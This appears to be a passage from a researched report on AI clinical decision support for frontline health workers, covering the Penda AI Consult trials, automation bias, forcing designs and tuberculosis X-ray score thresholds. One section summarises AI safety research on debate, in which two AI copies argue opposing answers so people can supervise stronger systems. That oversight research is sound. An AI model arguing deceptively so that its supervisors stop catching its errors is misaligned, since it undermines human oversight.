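Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where about half of the officers had the new AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool or the study, rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits. Officers with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in choosing investigations, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were larger after Penda started coaching officers to resolve red alerts. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers work at OpenAI or Penda.

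Alert colours loosely tracked the quality of care. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Many plans that a physician would fault therefore got a green tick, which gives the officer nothing to disagree with. The Mumbai callers had much the same difficulty, because they couldn't see which names the model had left off their list.

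In follow-up calls about eight days after the visit, which only about four in ten patients answered, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (8% compared with 12%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they came for.

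In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the tool helped patients at Penda. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

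Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure with AI Consult were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with no effect. The raw failure rate was higher with AI Consult but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other.

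The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failure but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of its senior researchers, told the US broadcaster NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026). Another of the researchers, Alastair Denniston, points out that many of the illnesses that bring people to a clinic also get better whatever the officer does (University of Birmingham, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*).

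As in Kano, physicians who read the notes preferred the AI group's. The odds of a higher rating for a diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as great in that group. The ratings may reflect better care, with an improvement too small to show up in 14 days. They may also reflect better note-writing, since officers were writing for software that reads notes and flags gaps.

### Which alerts did the clinical officers reject?

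The trial also shows what officers did with alerts of different quality. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They then assessed whether the officer had followed the advice. Combining the numbers from a flow diagram in the trial paper gives this breakdown:

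| Panel's rating of the alert | Followed | Partly followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

Officers rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe alerts and followed nine completely. They rejected unsafe alerts nearly twice as often as other alerts, a difference that chance would not easily explain and a better result than the Kano workers achieved. But unsafe alerts were so rare that the great majority of rejections were of sound advice. The panel judged only 18 of the 232 rejections to be clinically justified.

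The answer depends heavily on whether the 573 alerts that officers followed in part count as rejected. If they do, officers rejected 79% of the unsafe alerts and 81% of the others, and the figures no longer suggest good judgement. An officer might, for example, add the missing pulse rate but keep the unnecessary antibiotic, and the counts don't show which part of the alert mattered. The panel judged 487 of the 573 decisions unjustified.

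Rejecting a correct alert can have serious consequences. Korom and colleagues describe an infant who came to a Penda clinic with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, and who died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen. This happened in the first weeks of the programme, when red alerts did not always appear on screen. Nobody knows whether the officer saw them, so she may not have knowingly rejected the advice.

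### How selective does a worker have to be?

The earlier condition for the fever tool has a more general version, which covers any kind of advice. Suppose that a share *q* of the advice is wrong. A worker rejects wrong advice with probability *h* and right advice with probability *f*. If she followed everything, a share *q* of her decisions would be wrong. If she rejects some of the advice, two kinds of error remain: wrong advice that she follows, *q*(1 − *h*), and right advice that she rejects, (1 − *q*)*f*. Her rejections reduce the total only if

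*q* × *h* > (1 − *q*) × *f*, or equivalently *h* / *f* > (1 − *q*) / *q*.

The left side of the second version is her selectivity, and the right side depends only on the advice. If half of the advice is wrong, she need only reject wrong advice more often than right advice. Here are the figures for the two programmes:

| Programme | Share of advice that is wrong | Selectivity needed | Selectivity observed |
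|---|---|---|---|
| Kano, leaving out unclear recommendations | 40% | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| Kano, counting unclear ones as wrong | 47% | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Nairobi red alerts, counting neutral ones as right | 4.2% | 23 | 1.8 |

In Kano, the answer depends on how the unclear recommendations are counted. If they count as wrong, the workers rejected about 125 wrong recommendations and 124 right ones per 100 patients, so their judgement made almost no net difference. If they are left out, the workers would have come closer to the physicians' plans by following every LLM recommendation.

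In Nairobi, the officers rejected 17 unsafe alerts, but they also rejected 215 (22%) of the other alerts. Even if they had caught every unsafe alert, the losses would have outweighed the gains once they rejected more than about 4% of the others.

The formula makes several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

- All advice is either right or wrong. Many recommendations are harmless but useless, or right in one part and wrong in another.
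- A worker who rejects wrong advice then does the right thing. In practice she goes back to her own plan, and in Kano 64% of those plans already contained an error.
- Both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If following an unsafe alert were more than about 13 times as harmful as rejecting a sound one, the Nairobi rejections would have done more good than harm. That is possible when the unsafe alert recommends a dangerous drug and the sound one asks for a missing pulse rate.
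- The alternative is to follow everything. Compared with having no tool, the officers did well, since they fully followed 180 sound alerts and only nine unsafe ones.

The share of advice that is wrong matters most here, and estimates of it depend on who judges the advice. The Nairobi panel, which read the records, estimated 4.2%. In Kano, a comparison with physicians who had examined the patients gave an estimate between 35% and 47%. If the Nairobi officers remained as good at telling wrong alerts from right ones, their rejections would do more good than harm once more than 36% of the alerts were wrong. Reviewers who had met the patients might therefore have reached a different conclusion about the officers' judgement.

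The Kano measure covers all of the LLM's recommendations and counts every departure from one physician's plan, including trivial ones. The Nairobi panel looked only at red alerts, which AI Consult reserves for critical problems, and asked whether the advice was safe and appropriate. Both estimates fit the experience of Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer interviewed by NPR, who finds AI Consult's recommendations helpful about half the time but seldom wrong. She also described a baby boy with a fever and a stuffy nose whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

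Some of the 214 rejections that the panel judged unjustified may have been right for reasons the officer never typed. Unlike the Kano study, neither of the 2025 studies at Penda had a second clinician examine the patients, so we don't know how many of those rejections were right.

### What a better model does to the sum

Both of those studies used GPT-4o. Penda chose it partly because it was fast, and newer models have long since surpassed it. A better model would give wrong advice less often, so officers would have to be more selective about which advice they reject, as with the fever tool. If the share of wrong alerts fell from 4.2% to 1%, the selectivity they need would rise from 23 to 99. An officer who caught half of the wrong alerts could then reject no more than about one in 200 of the right ones.

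Workers should keep questioning the advice even as models improve, because a better model won't remove all kinds of error equally. In a survey of Penda's officers, one complained that AI Consult showed red for injected medicines even after the officer had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. A stronger model should recognize the vomiting as the reason for the injection, but it can't account for information missing from the record, such as a fever syrup that nobody entered.

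Abaluck and colleagues tested how much of the bad advice in Kano came from missing information. They replaced each worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the physician's, left the worker's plan unchanged and ran the LLM again. Per 100 patients, unhelpful recommendations about tests fell from 49 to 42, and helpful ones rose from 37 to about 47. Advice about prescriptions hardly changed. The LLM still made more than one unhelpful recommendation per patient, either because the physicians' notes also had gaps or because it interpreted the same facts differently.

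Fuller notes would therefore have corrected only some of the advice in Kano. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes of interpretation, so missing facts should account for a larger share of the remaining errors. Those are the errors a frontline worker is best placed to catch, because she can ask the mother what the child has taken. If she rejected advice only when she could name a fact the tool lacked, she would probably reject far fewer than 22% of the sound alerts.

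## What helps non-experts catch an AI's mistakes?

Several ways of presenting AI advice help people catch more of its mistakes, but most also lead people to reject more of its good advice. The evidence comes mainly from online volunteers and hospital clinicians. None of the experiments below involved workers with a few weeks of training, so we can only infer how the results apply to ASHAs.

### Better than people alone, worse than the AI

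*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, which puts results from different tasks on one scale. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

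Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 70% of unassisted people. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could be used for that second result, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

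A community health worker with a strong model will probably do better than one without it, but she will miss some of the benefit it could have given her. Gains were larger in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the division of work as a hypothesized cause, because those experiments also differed from the others in other ways.

### Where the model's knowledge goes missing

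A village programme can't use the AI alone, because somebody has to examine the child and type in the facts. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost at that step in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Each person chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that informed the choice. Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

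When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a condition.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, a loss of roughly 26 percentage points caused by what people typed and how the models interpreted it. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message lacked necessary information, although the person had all of it on the page. Another 34 points were lost because people left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. People were also hardly better at choosing among the suggestions than if they had picked at random: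 about 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, compared with 39% of those people finally listed.

In one case, two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Neither could have known from the screen that a slightly different message would have changed the advice.

These models are old, and newer ones may be better at follow-up questions. A community health worker has seen more fevers than most of the volunteers. But the volunteers had every symptom in writing, while she has to get the facts from a worried mother before she can type anything.

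### Answering before the advice appears

One remedy is to make the person record her own answer before she sees the AI's. She can then compare the two and easily notice a disagreement. However, she may defend her first answer because it is hers.

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation*, compared answering before seeing the AI's advice with seeing the advice at once. Fourteen radiologists read 240 knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, using each order for half of the scans. When they answered first, their accuracy rose only from 76% to 77% after they saw the advice. When they saw the advice at once, their accuracy was 84%. In a second study, 44 medical professionals read heart tracings with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw the advice at once were right 82% of the time, compared with 66% for those who answered first.

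*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians made better diagnoses with AI than without it, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. However, clinicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. The workers in Kano wrote their own plans before seeing the AI's recommendations, but still followed about a third of the unhelpful ones.

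Cabitza and colleagues used answers that clinicians had already given to simulate another arrangement. The first reader never sees the AI's opinion. If the AI disagrees with her, a second reader, who sees neither opinion, decides. This was the most accurate arrangement in three of four datasets, including the knee scans (87%). It did badly on the heart tracings (63%), where unaided readers were right only 54% of the time.

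Their formula shows why. Let *H* be the accuracy of each reader and *A* the accuracy of the AI, and assume that their errors are independent. The final decision is then right with probability

*H* × *A* + (1 − *H*) × *A* × *H* + *H* × (1 − *A*) × *H*.

In the first term, the reader and the AI agree on the right answer. In the other two, one of them is wrong and the second reader sides with the one who is right. Some rearranging shows that this beats the AI alone only if

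*A* / (1 − *A*) < (*H* / (1 − *H*))².

Readers who are right 80% of the time would improve on any AI that is right less than 94% of the time, but for readers who are right 60% of the time, that threshold falls to 69%. Asking another CHW with the same training may therefore do little good when the tool is strong, though asking a nurse could still help.

### Forcing a pause

Designers have also tried to interrupt people before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an early and influential test of this approach, called "cognitive forcing", with 199 online volunteers in the United States. They looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the questions. Some volunteers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others first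 had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer.

The three kinds of interruption worked about equally well. This is how often people identified the right ingredient:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The middle row can be calculated from the other two and how often the AI was right. The pause more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but they also made less use of its right answers, so their overall score hardly changed. By these rounded averages, a pause raises scores by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers them by 5 when it is right. A pause is worth adding only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, or if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

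The benefit also varied with people's "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Volunteers who scored low on it got better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only high scorers clearly improved at the complete task, which included choosing a good substitute. People also handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for a programme that needs workers to keep using its app.

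Forcing doesn't always work, even against wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In all of these studies, the prompt was also new to the participants. A health worker who sees the same prompt with every patient for a year will probably learn to tap through it. Penda's team feared its clinical officers would do the same with too many alerts.

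### Reasons that a worker can check

An explanation may give someone a way to test the advice, or it may just make the advice more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. "Refer: 62 breaths a minute" meets that condition because a worker can count the baby's breaths again, but "Refer: similar to earlier severe cases" doesn't include a measurement she can repeat.

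Pointing to the relevant part of the input may not be enough to help people catch an AI's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online volunteers on decisions about tutoring. Wrong suggestions misled people in every format. When the AI showed a wrong label without any explanation, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and volunteers about 76%. Highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect on over-reliance. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that visual explanations improved people's reliance on the AI only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance.

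*AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. Those gains are averages over right and wrong advice, so they don't necessarily contradict the evidence above. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people agree with everything will raise their average score and also make its mistakes harder to catch.

The symptom list that ASHAs asked for in the jaundice study would expose a wrong input, such as a mistyped breathing rate. It would expose a missing input, such as the fever syrup, only if it also showed the gap, for example with the line "medicines taken today: not recorded".

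### Training, and practice on the AI's errors

Teaching people that AI makes mistakes is probably the most common remedy, but a 2025 trial in Pakistan suggests that it is not enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

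The doctors whose AI advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice contained none. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score covers all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the average drop in those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the AI, though nobody had told them to.

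The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. It also had no group without AI, so the doctors given flawed advice may have done as well as they would have unaided. But the participants had medical degrees, an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and no patient in the room.

Workers with less training will probably be easier to mislead. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. *Selective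 Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared physicians with advanced practice providers (clinicians such as nurse practitioners) and found a similar pattern. Inaccurate AI reduced accuracy from 64% to 58% among the physicians and from 68% to 45% among the advanced practice providers, although the groups were too small to be sure of the difference.

The radiologists never read mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether the inexperienced ones lacked skill or only confidence in what they saw. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and an ASHA will often find a diagnosis hard to check.

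Dratsch and colleagues also made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the AI's credibility. A worker's first weeks with a good tool would look much the same. Practice on cases where the AI is wrong would counter the trust this builds. In a training session, workers could go through old cases, decide whether to refer each child, look at the AI's advice, and then learn what was really wrong with the child. Some of the advice would contain the kinds of errors the tool is known to make. In ordinary work, an ASHA seldom learns what was really wrong.

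None of the trials described here tested such practice. The Pakistani course covered critical evaluation in general, rather than having participants repeatedly try to catch a particular kind of error and find out whether they were right. If half of the practice advice is wrong, workers may conclude that half of the real advice is wrong too and start rejecting good referrals. They need to learn to recognise when the tool fails, for example when a patient has recently taken medicine that the tool never asks about.

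### Hearing both sides

AI safety researchers have proposed a more ambitious remedy, called debate, for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. Each copy can win by exposing the other's false claims, so the person may be able to recognise the better case even if they couldn't have made it themselves. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for an answer that is wrong half the time.

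Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 lay judges assess claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Debate, in which judges could question the debaters over three rounds, raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single AI adviser left it at about 60%. Judges who started out wrong came round 75% of the time when the adviser was right, but those who started out right gave up the correct answer 51% of the time when the adviser was wrong.

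Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found much the same with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific topics. Across five experiments with people, which produced 507 judgements, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser brought no improvement. Accuracy started low partly by design, since about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Each question had two possible answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

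Groups of judges did better when the researchers combined their votes using weights (65.3%). Discussion was riskier because, in panels without much diversity, outnumbered members switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. ASHAs who discuss their doubts with one another, as many in Rajasthan do, could have the same problem.

Testing people with a single adviser that is wrong half the time is unrealistic, because nobody would deploy such a tool. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic adviser. Its 192 lay participants each answered four questions, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, with help from an LLM that was right about three of the four. All of them could question the LLM freely, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

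Participants who read both arguments ended up 73% accurate and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Accepting the LLM's answer every time would have scored 75%. In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments helped when the LLM was wrong. But these participants also moved less towards the LLM's answers overall, so part of the benefit may again have come from general scepticism.

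Showing two possible answers without arguments is quicker. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when its first choice was right. When its first choice was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people chatting with an LLM had done better than either the LLM or people working alone. They concluded that some participants knew things the model didn't, which probably contributed to their success, and that this advantage will shrink as models improve. The prediction seems right for general medical knowledge, but two models debating the feverish boy's temperature would still miss the syrup unless the worker mentioned it.

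### Ten minutes and a shared phone

Full debates wouldn't fit into a ten-minute consultation. The COVID-19 sessions took about 11 minutes, and participants in *Confirmation bias* spent about seven minutes on a question. Carro and colleagues' debates ran to as many as 600 words, which is a lot to read in front of a family, and some ASHAs have trouble reading a single sentence. If relatives can see the phone, a father who doesn't want to pay for the bus could also point to the argument for staying at home. One short line with the best reason for the other choice would be more practical, but these experiments don't show whether it would work.

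A 30-second wait is manageable for one patient, but over 20 patients it adds up to ten minutes, the length of a consultation, and the next worker waits longer for the shared phone. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving such interruptions for the few cases where they are likely to change the decision. In triage, that could mean asking one question before the app shows "treat at home" for a very young child.

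Recording the worker's own answer before showing the AI's advice takes only a tap or two, provided the app can identify which of the phone's users is answering. The results from Cabitza and colleagues give little reason to expect that requiring this for every patient would improve decisions. A programme might still want it for a sample of patients, because a worker's judgement is independent evidence about the tool only if she gives it before seeing the advice.

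Time pressure may make errors worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and this rate was the same with and without time pressure. Under pressure, though, their estimates seemed to be further from the truth. Health workers in a hurry need a way to check the AI's advice that is short enough to finish.

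A reason that the health worker can check at the bedside suits these conditions best. Counting breaths again takes about a minute, and she can do it after handing back the phone. Practice at spotting the AI's errors takes no time from consultations, and a trainer could run it with printed cases at one of the refresher sessions that ASHAs are already supposed to attend. Collecting the cases is harder, because a programme can only build them from mistakes that somebody noticed and reported.

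## How does a tuberculosis X-ray score become a decision, and who can question it?

In tuberculosis screening, programme managers usually decide in advance which X-ray scores from the computer-aided detection (CAD) software lead to a test. Patients who score below this threshold generally go home. The health worker can often still refer someone who has symptoms, and some programmes let a doctor refer others. But the worker has little reason to question a low score when the patient feels well, and in a South African survey about four in five people with confirmed tuberculosis reported no symptoms.

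### From the first questions to treatment

Suppose a 54-year-old man comes to a screening van near his home. A worker asks whether he has had a cough, a fever, night sweats or weight loss, and he says no. A radiographer X-rays his chest, and about a minute later the software gives the image a score of 30 out of 100. If the threshold for further testing is 28, he gives a sputum sample, a laboratory machine checks it for DNA from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a positive result leads to treatment. If the threshold is 32, he goes home. His brother started tuberculosis treatment last month, but nobody has asked the man whether he lives with anyone who has the disease.

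The World Health Organization (WHO) warns that CAD scores are not percentages, so a score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of tuberculosis. In the South African survey, fewer than one in 25 people who scored 39 or more had the disease. Many products also produce a heatmap, which colours the areas of the X-ray that the software marks as abnormal.

The later steps usually catch false alarms but not missed cases. If the software flags a healthy man, the sputum test will usually clear him, though he has to take the test and worry for a few days. If the software clears a man who has tuberculosis, nobody tests him until he falls ill and seeks care.

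### What WHO recommends

WHO (2021) advised that CAD "may be used in place of human readers" of digital chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the evidence for it as low-certainty. According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, an expert panel who did not know the brands compared three products with human readers. Accuracy varied so much from place to place that the ranges for the products and the readers overlapped, and the panel saw little difference between them. The panel added that many clinics rely on general practitioners, who may read X-rays less well than the readers in these comparisons.

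WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025) updated the policy on computer-aided detection (CAD). Six products met WHO's standards, according to the announcement in *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a page from the European patients' group EATG. WHO still doesn't recommend CAD for children under 15, and anyone who screens positive still needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

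WHO describes four ways to combine the software with human readers, meaning doctors or radiologists. They differ in which of the software's mistakes a reader has a chance to correct:

| Model | What the human reads | What the human can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Software first | Only X-rays the software calls abnormal | Needless referrals |
| Software first, with a check | The abnormal X-rays and a share of the normal ones | Needless referrals and a few missed cases |
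| Side by side | Every X-ray | Needless referrals and missed cases |
| Software alone | None | Nothing |

Of the three models that keep a human reader, the software-first model saves the most reading time. However, the reader sees only the X-rays that the software flags, so she can cancel a referral but can't add one for a case the software missed.

WHO's draft specification for product quality checks (WHO, 2024) covers only software that replaces a human reader, not software that assists one. It requires manufacturers to show that their software reads X-rays accurately, but not that doctors or health workers make better decisions with it. It leaves one judgement to a person, a trained radiographer, who has to check that the image is good enough and notice things like implants that might make the software misread the X-ray.

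### What a threshold costs

Between May 2018 and May 2019, a health survey in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, X-rayed 9,914 people aged 15 and over. Laboratory tests confirmed tuberculosis in 99 of them. The survey used version 5 of CAD4TB, Dutch software, and started with a threshold score of 60. Earlier studies, mostly of clinic patients, had found that this threshold caught more than 80% of cases.

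That threshold was far too high for this population. Among the first 1,090 people, the software flagged only 54 of the 198 X-rays that a radiologist later called abnormal. Staff had already sent 131 people home without a sputum test and had to try to reach them. They got samples from 109 and couldn't find the other 22. The team then lowered the threshold to 25.

The survey's results make it possible to compare different ways of choosing whom to test:

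| Who gets a sputum test | People to test | Cases found | Cases missed | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a symptom | 1,056 | 20 | 79 | 53 |
| Anyone who scores 25 or more | 5,906 | 95 | 4 | 62 |
| Anyone who scores 39 or more | 2,820 | 82 | 17 | 34 |
| Anyone whose X-ray the radiologist calls abnormal | 2,002 | 80 | 19 | 25 |

Lowering the threshold from 39 to 25 finds 13 more people with tuberculosis but requires 3,086 more tests, or about 237 for each extra case. The extra tests were acceptable in the survey because its aim was to find as many cases as possible. A health department that pays for its own test cartridges might well choose 39 and spend the money elsewhere. Either choice is defensible, but a worker in the van can't choose the threshold patient by patient, because she doesn't know how many tests the laboratory has left or who else needs them.

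Changing the threshold by one point can affect who is diagnosed. The researchers later ran the same X-rays through version 6 of the software. A threshold of 47 would have found 82 cases with 2,348 tests. Raising it to 48 would have reduced the tests to 1,997 but found only 76 cases, six fewer.

The numbers of missed cases are minimums because nobody collected sputum from 3,772 people who had no symptoms and scored below 25, and another 1,112 couldn't produce any at the site. The number of confirmed cases is also a little uncertain, because 24 of the 99 had only a trace of bacterial DNA, which might not mean active disease.

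### Why the same score means different things

A programme can't simply copy its threshold from South Africa, where matching the radiologist's sensitivity required a threshold of about 39 with version 5 and about 47 with version 6. A programme that installs an update and keeps its old threshold may therefore start sending a different share of people for tests without anyone deciding to. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) recommends rechecking the threshold after every substantial update.

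Products differ even more than versions do. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products on X-rays of 3,901 adults in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Viet Nam who had gone to a clinic after coughing for at least two weeks. With each product set to catch 90% of tuberculosis cases, the best, CAD4TB, cleared 73.5% of people without the disease, and the worst cleared 30.9%. A clinic would therefore test about 27 of every 100 patients without tuberculosis if it used CAD4TB, and 69 if it used the worst product. Three of the seven met the minimum target for such a test, which is to catch 90% of cases and clear 70% of people without the disease.

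Accuracy also varied by country and by type of patient. Adjusting the threshold for each group helped, except for people who had HIV, were 50 or older, or had previously had tuberculosis.

An earlier version of the comparison gives more detail. In Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *An independent, multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison of automated chest x-ray algorithms*, the threshold at which CAD4TB caught 90% of cases overall caught only 80% in Tanzania. Lowering it enough to catch 90% there would have meant testing more than half of the people without tuberculosis. Here is how often CAD4TB cleared people without the disease when the researchers gave each group its own threshold and kept sensitivity at 90%:

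| Group | Share of people without tuberculosis cleared |
|---|---|
| Men | 73% |
| Women | 64% |
| People who had tuberculosis before | 58% |
| People with HIV | 46% |

The two lowest figures have plausible explanations. Tuberculosis can leave lasting marks on the lungs, so a healed patient may still have an abnormal X-ray. People with HIV often have fewer bacteria and fainter lung changes, so the software has less to detect. In KwaZulu-Natal, however, where 30% of those X-rayed had HIV, the software's accuracy didn't differ significantly between people with and without it. The researchers there suggest that widespread HIV treatment had restored many people's immune systems, which may make tuberculosis look more typical on their X-rays.

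This variation gives the frontline worker an advantage over the software, because she can ask a patient whether he has had tuberculosis before. CAD products, at least in 2023, didn't use a patient's age or medical history to calculate the score. But the answer doesn't tell her what to do, because a healed scar is a reason to discount a high score, while someone who has had tuberculosis is also more likely than most people to get it again. A programme could set a separate threshold for these patients, which is safer than leaving each worker to guess how many points to subtract for a scar.

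### How Manila chose its threshold

The Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD)* lists four ways to choose a threshold, from a full research study to "set and forget". A full study usually means testing many people regardless of their score, which takes more time and money than many programmes have.

In Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, the charity Médecins Sans Frontières and the city's health department adjusted the threshold over their project's first year with the software (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026, *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*).

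Before the software arrived, radiologists at the screening site sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test. The team ran those 641 X-rays through the software, CAD4TB version 7, and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would have sent about as many people as the radiologists did. The team chose 25 to miss fewer cases at the start. Matching the number of referrals made the change easier for staff to accept, but it didn't guarantee that the software would choose the same people.

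The other limit was laboratory capacity. The laboratory could handle 30 tests a day from the site, which screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. In the first two weeks it referred 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28.

After nearly eight months, the team had enough results to see what other thresholds would have done:

| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found | Cases missed compared with 28 | Tests saved per case missed |
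|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 0 | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 | 57 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 | 37 |
| 60 | 639 | 252 | 88 | 18 |

The manufacturer recommended a threshold of 60, which would have missed about a quarter of these cases. The team chose 32, so the man who scored 30 would have had a test in June 2023 but not in July. The share of people the software referred fell from 32.6% to 24.7%. The share of everyone screened who tested positive fell from 4.9% to 4.2%, but different people came to the site in the two periods, so the threshold may not explain the whole drop.

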